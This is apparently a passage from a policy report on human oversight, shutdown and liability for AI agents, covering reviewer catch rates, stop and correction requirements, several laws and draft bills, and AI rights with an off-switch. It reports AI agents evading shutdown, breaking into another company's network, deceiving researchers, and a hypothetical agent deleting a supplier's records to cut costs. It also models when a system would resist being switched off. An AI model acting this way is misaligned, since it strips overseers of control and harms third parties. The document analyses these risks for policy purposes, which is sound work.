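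People readily spotted the errors that the check exposed, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden ones (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience of using AI agents made no difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the error, against 5.8 where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the error, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers notice more.

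Participants' confidence was nearly the same whether they had caught the error or not, so an employer can't rely on a reviewer's assurance that the work is fine. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Those who caught one hidden error and missed the other generally rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch such errors and that people must supervise agents while they work. But a person who works alongside agents may still catch few of their errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments that a human ran with a team of AI agents. The human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents working under a lead agent. The lead agent made more errors than anyone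 else on the team, but it also caught 41% to 48% of all errors, including many of its own. It also corrected the human, who at one point said that the team had collected no data when the files were already on the disk.

These percentages probably don't carry over directly to a bank or a benefits office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. In the coding experiment, a third of the tasks contained a hidden error. A reviewer whose system is wrong in only 2% of cases may well catch a smaller share of the errors. She would probably also reject fewer correct outputs, and few experiments measure this properly.

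### When the machine is better than its supervisor

In medicine the supervisor may now be much less accurate than the system. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors. The test, described in an earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or AI starts with a short summary of the case and must ask specific questions to get any other findings from a second model, which holds the file. The test also counts what the examinations would cost.

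MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

If a hospital gave these doctors the final say and they always replaced the system's diagnosis with their own, accuracy on the hard cases would fall from 83% to 36%. The result therefore depends on how well a doctor can tell when the system is wrong. Even if she found the correct diagnosis every time she rejected a wrong one, she would break even on the hard cases only if she were about five times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one (83 ÷ 17 ≈ 4.9). For the emergency cases the ratio is four. A doctor who solves about a third of the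 hard cases herself will often not know what to put in place of the diagnosis she rejects. Sterz and colleagues call it ironic that the people whose imperfections a system is supposed to overcome end up supervising it.

This is an argument against a general right to overrule the system in cases like these, but the doctor could still help, because she and the system may get different patients wrong. If she recognised most of the 17 cases that the system got wrong, and left the others alone, the two together would do better than either alone. We can't tell from the published figures whether doctors can do this, because the figures compare the system and the doctors working separately.

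Simulated cases have other limits. Doctors get an accurate answer to every question from a file, whereas real patients forget symptoms, misdescribe them or arrive unconscious. Journals choose cases because they are puzzling, so the 36% reflects problems that a general physician rarely meets. The doctors worked alone, but in practice they would call a specialist. EconoTimes notes that a correct diagnosis in a simulation doesn't show that patients would recover better.

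Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in which patients would talk to the system and researchers would compare its assessments with the physicians' own. The study would use real patients instead of simulated ones, but it would again assess the system and the physicians separately. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that another study in *Science* found that OpenAI's older model o1 outperformed physicians on diagnostic tasks that included real emergency department cases. The article still recommends such models only as an addition to a doctor's judgement until hospitals have tested them on new patients.

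### When review adds errors

A careful reviewer can make an accurate system worse. At a hypothetical benefits agency, an AI makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a day and gets 200 wrong. A person reviews every decision. The reviewers catch 40% of the errors, about the same share as in the coding experiment, but they also overturn 3% of the correct decisions.

The reviewers correct 80 of the agency's 200 errors and leave 120. They also turn 294 of the 9,800 correct decisions into wrong ones, so the agency ends with 414 errors. At five minutes per decision, the reviews take 833 hours, a full working day for about 105 people.

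| Reviewers | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Catch 40%, overturn 3% of correct decisions | 80 | 294 | 414 |
| Catch 100%, overturn 3% | 200 | 294 | 294 |
| Catch 40%, overturn 0.5% | 80 | 49 | 169 |
| Catch 80%, overturn 0.5% | 160 | 49 | 89 |

The system in the example is right 98% of the time, so it makes 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. Review therefore reduces errors only if reviewers are more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. If they catch 40% of the errors, review adds errors overall when they overturn more than about 0.8% of the correct decisions. Even reviewers who caught every error would leave the agency worse off if they overturned 3% of the correct decisions. To improve on the system, a reviewer who sees its answer has to be right more than 98% of the time. Most managers would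 consider the example reviewers' accuracy of about 96% excellent, but these reviewers add more errors than they remove.

Reducing errors is also not enough to make the review worth its cost. The reviewers in the fourth row of the table prevent a net 31 errors a day, and each error prevented takes 27 hours of work. Those in the last row prevent a net 111, at seven and a half hours each. Whether either is a good use of public money depends on how much a wrong decision harms the claimant.

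If the system had been wrong in 20% of cases, the original reviewers would have reduced the errors from 2,000 to 1,440. They remove more errors than they add as long as the system's error rate is above about 7%. Review that helped when the agency bought its first system can therefore increase errors after a few upgrades, even though the reviewers are as good as ever. A law that requires review permanently would keep it in place even then.

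The example treats all errors as equally harmful. If the 80 corrected errors were wrongly stopped payments and the 294 new ones were small overpayments, review might be worthwhile, but only if a wrongly stopped payment does at least 3.7 times as much harm as a small overpayment (294 ÷ 80). California's rule that a doctor must review refusals of treatment but not approvals follows the same logic.

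The agency could also review fewer decisions. Suppose its system can flag the 500 decisions it rates as least certain, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. The same reviewers would correct 48 errors and add about 11, leaving 163 errors in total. The work would take 42 hours and need just over five people. Review would then reduce errors without any improvement in the reviewers, provided that the certainty ratings are a good guide to where the errors are. The other 80 errors would not be reviewed, because they are in decisions the system rated as more certain.

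### What the error count leaves out

Defenders of oversight can accept these figures and still argue that it has purposes besides accuracy. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, links oversight to fairness in three senses: freedom from discrimination, accountability and empathy. The experiment on hiring and lending bears on discrimination, and its results are discouraging. Accountability and empathy concern how an institution treats people, which error counts don't measure.

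The case for contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision, is the easiest to make. A claimant who objects can bring evidence that was never in the file, such as a hospital letter or proof that the agency confused her with someone else. A reviewer who sees only the file the system used lacks that evidence. People who object also have reason to think that something went wrong, so appeals direct reviewers' time to cases that are more likely to contain errors. Appeals don't help people who are too ill or frightened to object, and they rarely catch payments made by mistake, which recipients have little reason to challenge. Still, these arguments support a right to a human hearing on request much more strongly than a requirement to check every decision in advance.

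Legitimacy is a reason to give some decisions to humans even when this makes the decisions less accurate, as with Italy's rule for judges. In the example, the loss of accuracy is 214 extra wrong decisions a day, which a parliament could reasonably accept for prison sentences and reject for housing benefit. Green's warning also applies here, since an official who approves everything adds no legitimacy.

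The argument about rare disasters is stronger than the averages suggest, because a few errors can be far worse than the rest or can all have the same cause. Suppose an update makes the agency's system stop payments to everyone in one district, which affects 500 of the day's 10,000 decisions. A supervisor who checks a random 100, which takes about a day, would expect to see five of the affected decisions, and the chance that she would see none is below 1%. Sampling of this kind, which Utah's prescription pilot adopts in its last stage, takes little staff time and is a good defence against failures that affect many people at once, but it would almost always miss a single catastrophic decision.

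The supervisor must also recognise the disaster when she sees it. The X-ray experiments are more favourable to humans on this point than the catch rates suggest. The agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. An agent that reads only the logs might miss a result that is consistent with the code but physically impossible. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which human operators caught a machine's errors. It is nearly impossible to measure by experiment how often people would catch the rarest and most serious errors, because staging them often enough to count the results would mean they were no longer rare.

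### Designs that researchers have tested

If people supervise badly because the system gives them too little help, better design should improve the results. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from small experiments.

A clearer display of the agent's work seems the most obvious improvement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface for an agent that searches the web. The ordinary interface lists the agent's steps, with screenshots and summaries. The new one also lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used both interfaces to judge finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. They liked the new interface and took 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with it, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary one.

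The reviewers' accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% with the new interface. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this confidence, since a tick also appeared when the agent wrongly judged that it had met a requirement. The interface would probably impress an inspector, so regulators have reason to ask how reviewers perform with a display as well as what it shows.

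Feedback looks more promising. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the rest. They fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, though some of that gain may come from practice, because there was no comparison group without feedback. They remained as confident as before, and their confidence matched their results no better. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and guidance on when to override the AI, both of which the professionals in its study had asked for.

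A visible failure also made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants who met a hidden error straight after a failed check caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop holds in larger studies, an employer who plants errors to keep reviewers alert would have to plant them often.

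Another design limits what the human can choose. The system offers a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability fixed in advance, say 95%. A person picks from the set unless it has only one answer, in which case the system decides alone. Sterz and colleagues report that for certain tasks people decided more accurately when they could choose only from the set. This fits the benefits example, since the design sends people the doubtful cases and prevents them from overturning the clear ones. But it works by taking away part of the supervisor's power to overrule the system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the supervisor of a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse any output, so a provider could not simply adopt the version that improved accuracy.

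Developers can also correct a system before anyone supervises it. In the hiring and lending experiment, removing gender and nationality from the model reduced gender bias more than warning people about a biased model did. This lowered accuracy somewhat, and the reviewers' own preferences still influenced the outcome.

The Parliament Magazine's article argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight, which would apply Green's demand for evidence to each workplace. The benefits agency could mix files with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work and measure how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. To be reasonably sure that reviewers overturn fewer than 0.8% of correct decisions, the agency would have to see them pass about 375 correct files without overturning one (0.992³⁷⁵ ≈ 0.05). At five minutes a file, that would take about 31 hours,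 much less than the 833 hours the agency would otherwise spend every day on reviews that might be adding errors.

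## Requirements that AI can be stopped and corrected

A reviewer who notices a mistake can act on it only if the system follows her instructions. Lawmakers usually call this "control", but the term is too vague for an inspector to test. It covers at least five abilities, and a system may have only some of them.

### What a regulator could test

**Stopping** a system means ending everything it has started. The shopkeeper failed to do this when she shut down one copy of her agent and it kept trading from other servers. Her agent might also have had orders awaiting confirmation, or smaller programs doing parts of its job. An inspector could test this by giving the stop command without warning on an ordinary working day and timing how long it takes until the last action. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day acts about every 17 seconds, so a stop that takes ten minutes allows about 35 more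 actions. The inspector should also check that stopping the agent is safe, for example that the cold rooms in a medicine warehouse stay cold after the agent running it shuts down.

**Correcting** an AI means changing what it does and making the change last. Suppose the shopkeeper tells her agent to drop a supplier that uses child labour. A week later, an inspector could check whether the agent and all its copies still obey, and whether it now buys that supplier's goods through a wholesaler. A correction is harder to verify than a stop, which anyone can see, because an inspector can only infer the change from a sample of the agent's behaviour.

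**Limiting an AI system's reach** means restricting the money, accounts, networks and computing power it can use, which limits the harm it can do before anyone intervenes. An inspector could test this by leaving a password that the agent will find but isn't permitted to use, then checking whether the system blocks any attempt to use it and alerts someone. The break-in at Hugging Face was first of all a failure of these limits, since OpenAI's agents reached another company's network from inside an experiment.

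**Withdrawing** a model means taking it out of use everywhere, like recalling a faulty drug. To do this, the developer has to know who is running it, including firms that have built it into their own products. A regulator could test this by naming a version, giving the developer a day to list every customer using it, and then calling some of those customers to check the list.

Before release, the developer would have to prove that a model can be stopped and corrected by showing test results, preferably from tests run by outsiders. Researchers have found that, under certain conditions, some models try to avoid being shut down. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary work might also obey only during the test, which is a reason to repeat the tests after release. Proof at release also comes late, because the developer's staff may already have been using the model for months.

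Running many copies of an AI makes each of these abilities harder to achieve. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and the stop command fails independently on each copy once in 1,000 times. About ten copies will keep running, and the chance that all of them stop is roughly one in 22,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, the company would need a failure rate of about five in a million for each copy, and demonstrating that would take at least several hundred thousand trials without a failure. It is better to cut off the servers or access keys that all the copies share than to rely on each copy to respond to the command. A regulator would then test that shared control, and should require a second one in case the first fails.

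### Stop functions in the EU, California and China

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement deals with the cold rooms, but the article sets no time limit and does not mention copies.

Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026), in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, regard the stop button as science fiction. They argue that AI systems work on strings of values that only other machines can read, so a supervisor can learn little from her screen about what the system is doing. They conclude that human oversight is technically impossible, and prefer to treat it as a way for the public to contest AI, which they explore through an art installation. They are partly right, because a person has to know when to stop a machine, but stopping it takes less insight than supervising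 it. A train passenger can pull the emergency brake without understanding the engine.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission does not need a court's permission, but the provider can challenge the decision in court afterwards.

California came close to adopting the most explicit shutdown rule. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, ending the training and stopping every copy and modified version under its control. The developer would also have had to write down when it would do this, taking into account any disruption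 a shutdown might cause to critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have needed a similar ability to cut off their customers, which would have provided a second, independent way to stop a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the threshold but a weak one of the shutdown duty, which a legislature could apply to any agent with access to money or infrastructure.

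Chinese guidance also treats loss of control as a risk. The official but non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) recommends that people keep control at key stages and be able to cut a system off in extreme situations. Chinese scholars have proposed more detailed rules. One proposal is *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* by Weng (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Communist Party's Central Party School. Weng wants critical AI systems to have a physical cut-off that is independent of their software, like the relay that trips when a circuit overloads. Weng would also classify models that write code by themselves as highly dangerous and audit them monthly.

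The physical cut-off is a good idea because a system's output, however persuasive or devious, cannot affect a relay. It works best where a system runs on known machines in one building. For systems that run in many countries, Weng proposes a worldwide mechanism that would let any region that detects an extreme risk freeze particular functions everywhere until a safety assessment is complete. Few governments would accept this, because a rival could switch off their hospitals' software by declaring an emergency.

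### Disclosure instead of shutdown

After the veto, American states focused on making developers document their models' dangers rather than on whether developers could shut the models down. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. A developer that violates its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, but it chooses which commitments to include.

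New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that takes effect in January 2027 drops this ban and resembles California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a shutdown procedure works, but only if the developer's framework describes one.

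Disclosure laws therefore depend on companies setting limits and keeping to them, which does happen. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it. People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, which made it particularly important that OpenAI could correct it.

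This was a costly decision, and it counts against the view that companies will release anything they can sell. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and no American law would have stopped it from releasing the model. A company's own staff can also still use a model that it withholds from customers. A rule that applied only to releases would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

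### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the federal government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, test the companies' models periodically and report any imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours of finding it. The government would then have to go to court, where a judge in Washington, D.C. could halt the model, according to The News International's *What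 Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

There is a good argument for involving a judge, because a ministry that could ban any model at will could use that power to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that this worry is reasonable.

The "imminent" threshold is harder to defend, because a model's danger usually depends on what somebody may do with it over the following year. If a model has a 1% chance of helping someone to kill 10,000 people within that year, the expected number of deaths is 100, yet a company's lawyer could plausibly argue that nothing is imminent. The test also ignores most of the abilities that a regulator could check, so a developer that had never built a way to shut down its agents could go on selling them until one was about to cause a catastrophe.

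The evaluators have a conflict of interest too. The companies are allowed to pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Firms pay their financial auditors on the same terms, and auditors who want next year's contract have sometimes overlooked many problems.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argues that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. No federal statute now lets the government block a model for being dangerous, but the draft would override some state laws, and states are already in court. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A federal law that allowed a model to be blocked only to prevent imminent catastrophe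 could close off cases like this. Anthropic has promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The bill could avoid most of the delay and still require a judge's approval for longer suspensions. Congress could let the Commerce Department suspend a model for, say, 14 days on reasonable evidence of serious danger, after which the suspension would lapse unless a court extended it. A mistaken suspension would cost the company two weeks of sales. The threshold could also include a failed shutdown test, which an evaluator can observe without predicting how many people will die.

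| Text | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Stop function that leaves a high-risk system in a safe state | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California SB 1047 | Ability to carry out a full shutdown, before training begins | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
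| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Audits start in 2028 |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Human control at key stages and a cut-off for extreme situations | Not binding |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators; a court can block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Under revision |

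### Prohibiting superintelligence

All these rules assume that people can build a system first and test afterwards whether they can stop it. Many researchers reject that order for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Yuval Noah Harari.

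The proposal rests on the strongest form of the irreversibility argument. A stop button is useful against a system that malfunctions, but much less useful against one that can foresee and prevent its use. People might then be unable to correct the system after its first serious failure, so testing it after construction would come too late.

To enact this, a legislator would have to define superintelligence by something an inspector can measure before it exists. Whether a system outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks can be tested only after it is built. Computing power is easier to measure, since the largest training runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing power. A threshold that is sensible today would therefore allow a far more capable system in a few years unless someone kept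 lowering it.

The condition for lifting the ban is also difficult. Scientists need evidence to show that they can control superintelligence, and the best evidence would come from having one. A law could instead require developers to demonstrate control at each level of ability before moving to the next, so that people learn something while they wait. But a system may obey only because it can't yet do anything else, and then a perfect record at one level is poor evidence about the next. I think supporters of a ban and those who prefer licences and tests disagree mainly about how much such evidence is worth, and nobody has settled the question.

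On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits asked a court for something close to a ban. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

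- letting AI systems build ever better versions of themselves
- creating AI that equals or surpasses humans across the board
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their makers may be unable to contain

The claim about hacking looks the strongest, because breaking into computers is already illegal and AI agents have done it. The claim about superintelligence looks the weakest, because no statute forbids developing it. The plaintiffs therefore have to argue that the work is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. Much of their evidence consists of executives' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Such warnings are evidence that a company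 knew of a risk, but not that taking the risk was illegal.

The plaintiffs also need to have lost something themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 in a case against an insurer. Even if they win, a judge may prefer a narrower order, such as one barring the companies from running agents with open internet access until they have better safeguards. A freeze would bind only these defendants, so their competitors could carry on.

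However, legal pressure can work without a ruling. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida filed its motion in September, and that the company says it will not resume until it has added safeguards. But a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down, so a legislature that wants developers to pause together should give them an exemption from competition law.

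### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it and retrain it. The developer can no longer stop, correct or withdraw these copies. SB 1047 limited its full shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, so the bill's strictest duty would not have applied to copies that others had downloaded.

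Whoever runs an open-weight model can still switch it off, and a bank that runs one on its own servers can do so more easily than a bank that depends on a distant supplier. Releasing the weights passes control from one developer to thousands of operators, most of them law-abiding. A law can require each operator to have a working stop function, and can require data centres to cut off customers whose agents are doing harm. These rules do little to stop a criminal who runs a model on his own hardware.

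Publication is therefore the last point at which a regulator can act on every copy of a model at once. Most models are not dangerous enough to require this. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a promise to withdraw it would offer no protection after the first download, so the regulator would have to forbid publication or accept the risk. Forbidding publication would leave the most capable models with a few companies and make them harder for outsiders to examine.

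A different problem arises when people can stop a system but doing so would cause too much harm. Suppose a hospital's AI system has managed beds, staff rotas and drug orders for ten years. The clerks who used to do this have retired, and the paper forms no longer exist. The stop button works, but pressing it would endanger patients, so the manager leaves a faulty system running.

Weng proposes that a city that runs on AI keep a basic offline version of its systems that can maintain water and electricity when the main one fails. Weng also proposes that developers offer at least three technically different backups for each point of failure. Outsiders would test these before choosing a combination. Some tasks would keep a step that people must do by hand, so that they don't lose the skill. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already has a comparable rule for finance, which requires banks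 to have an exit strategy for outside technology services that support their critical functions.

A regulator could test whether a hospital can stop its AI system by having the hospital run without it for a day. This would be expensive and unpopular, and might harm patients if the hospital did it badly, so the test should start with one ward on a quiet day. If the hospital can't run even one ward without the system for a day, it has lost the ability to stop the system, regardless of its written procedures.

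### Suspending an AI system that has rights

The requirements described so far treat an AI system as property, which its owner may switch off without its consent. In an interview quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, Bengio points to signs of self-preservation in the most advanced models and warns that "giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark have expressed similar fears. The right to life is a person's most basic right, so if switching off an AI system amounts to killing it, courts would presumably have to forbid shutdown in most cases.

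Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the fear comes from confusing two kinds of switch. A kill-switch deletes a system, while an off-switch suspends it and saves its weights and current state, so that people can restart it exactly where it stopped. They don't argue for giving rights to current systems or for building systems that would deserve them. They regard a ban on such systems as a possible plan A and their own proposal as plan B.

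Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. Suppose a future AI system is a natural person, with fundamental rights that the state recognises but does not create.
2. It then plausibly has a right to continued existence, which would protect it from deletion.
3. Suspension does not violate this right, because the system's weights and state survive. It restricts only the system's liberty.
4. The law restricts people's liberty to protect others, as in quarantine, pre-trial detention and the involuntary commitment of dangerous patients.
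5. Humans have a right to life, and states have a duty to protect it.
6. So the state may suspend a dangerous AI person, provided that it follows a fair procedure.

The fourth and fifth steps rely on balancing rights, which courts do routinely. A court asks whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and whether a milder measure would achieve it. By this test, suspending an AI system is easier to justify than deleting it or imprisoning a human, because a suspended system doesn't age or experience its suspension as a prisoner does his confinement.

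Alexander and Simon imagine due process for AI persons. A specialised AI system without personhood would watch for danger signs and immediately suspend any AI person that showed them. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. Because the suspended system couldn't speak for itself, an agent it had chosen in advance would represent it. The board could restart the system, order retraining or continue the suspension, with further reviews at regular intervals. At each review, the government might have to show that no new technique could make the system safe. The system could be deleted only as a punishment after a criminal trial, if at all.

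This answers the legal worry convincingly. Human rights law does not require the authorities to hold a hearing before they isolate someone with a deadly infection, and the same principle would let them suspend an AI system first and hear its case afterwards. The power to act on a prediction is more troubling, as Alexander and Simon admit, because courts seldom allow the state to detain people for what they might do.

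They also make a weaker claim about safety. A system that expects deletion has every reason to resist, while a guarantee of storage and review would give it less reason to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system values its continued operation at 100, and that resistance succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise ends in deletion. If being switched off means deletion, compliance is worth nothing, so the system resists however small *q* is. If the law guarantees storage and the system expects a 50% chance of being restarted, compliance is worth 50, and it resists only if *q* is above 50%.

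The guarantee of a restart after retraining gives a system that wants to exist a reason to comply with being switched off. A system that mainly wants to achieve some goal may see no value in a restart, because the restarted system would no longer pursue that goal. The guarantee would then give it no reason to comply, and this is the kind of system people would most need to switch off. Alexander and Simon's criteria for personhood include a robust inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises, so a system with incorrigibly bad goals would probably not qualify. The law would let people switch it off freely, but by Alexander and Simon's own account it would presumably resist.

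Weng takes almost the opposite approach to incentives and would imprint AI with the idea that loss of control means self-destruction. This threat might deter a system that values its existence, but it would also give a system that has already misbehaved a strong reason to hide it.

The legal argument doesn't fully answer the political side of Bengio's worry. A legislature that recognised AI persons could include a broad suspension power in the same statute, but those persons and their human supporters would be entitled to campaign to narrow it. *Debatable AI Persons*, an essay by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, considers a compromise called "patchy rights" for systems whose status is uncertain. These systems would have full rights in some areas and none in others, and the authorities could pause or modify them far more readily than they could a human, but only through an official process.

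Lawmakers could require developers to store a withdrawn model instead of deleting it, even without deciding whether any AI system has rights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storage would preserve evidence for an investigation and let people reverse a mistaken shutdown. But thieves can steal a stored model and run it elsewhere, so the law would also have to require security strict enough to protect models that were too dangerous to keep running.

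## Who answers for what an AI does

Stopping an AI system prevents further harm, but it doesn't compensate anyone for the harm already done. Courts can make a person or company pay in four main ways: negligence, product liability, an employer's liability for its staff, and strict liability. An example shows how far each applies when an AI agent acts by itself.

A furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy timber, and its purchasing manager tells the agent to cut costs by 10%. The agent finds a cheaper source and cancels the remaining deliveries under a fixed contract with a sawmill. The sawmill's ordering system keeps issuing invoices, so the agent uses the furniture maker's login to delete them. This corrupts records the sawmill needs for all its customers. The sawmill loses $50,000 in profit on the contract and spends $200,000 restoring its data. The developer says the agent passed every test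 and the customer chose its permissions. The furniture maker, which deployed the agent, says it bought a reputable product and used the recommended settings. The manager, who used it, says she only asked for lower costs.

The sawmill can easily recover the $50,000, because the furniture maker promised to buy timber and didn't, and a party that breaks a contract normally has to pay whether or not it was at fault. The $200,000 is harder to recover, unless the sawmill's terms for using its ordering system already make customers pay for damage.

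### Negligence

The sawmill has to show that someone failed to take a reasonable precaution against a foreseeable harm. All three defendants will say that nobody could have foreseen an agent wrecking a supplier's records to save money. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) have a good answer in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Courts ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, and the exact way it happened matters much less. In published incidents, agents have already exceeded their instructions and done irreversible things, so a company that deploys one ought to know the risk.

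Even if a company could foresee a harm, it was not careless if preventing the harm would have cost more than the expected loss. Suppose the furniture maker's agent, with full access, had a 1% chance of doing $200,000 of damage, an expected loss of $2,000. Restricting its login to placing orders would have cost $500 in staff time, so the furniture maker was careless not to do it. If the chance was 0.1%, the expected loss was $200, so leaving the login alone was reasonable and the sawmill bears the whole loss. Negligence law has always left some victims uncompensated in this way. Autonomy probably increases their number, because a careful company can now set off thousands of decisions that no person reviews.

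American law also imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss by accident, so the sawmill would have to persuade the court that corrupted data counts as damaged property.

A court in San Francisco may soon consider how much an AI developer should have foreseen. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. It describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In August, several state attorneys general had listed warning signs in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), including notes an agent had left explaining how agents could free themselves from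 OpenAI's internal constraints. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it does little to show that the harm was unforeseeable.

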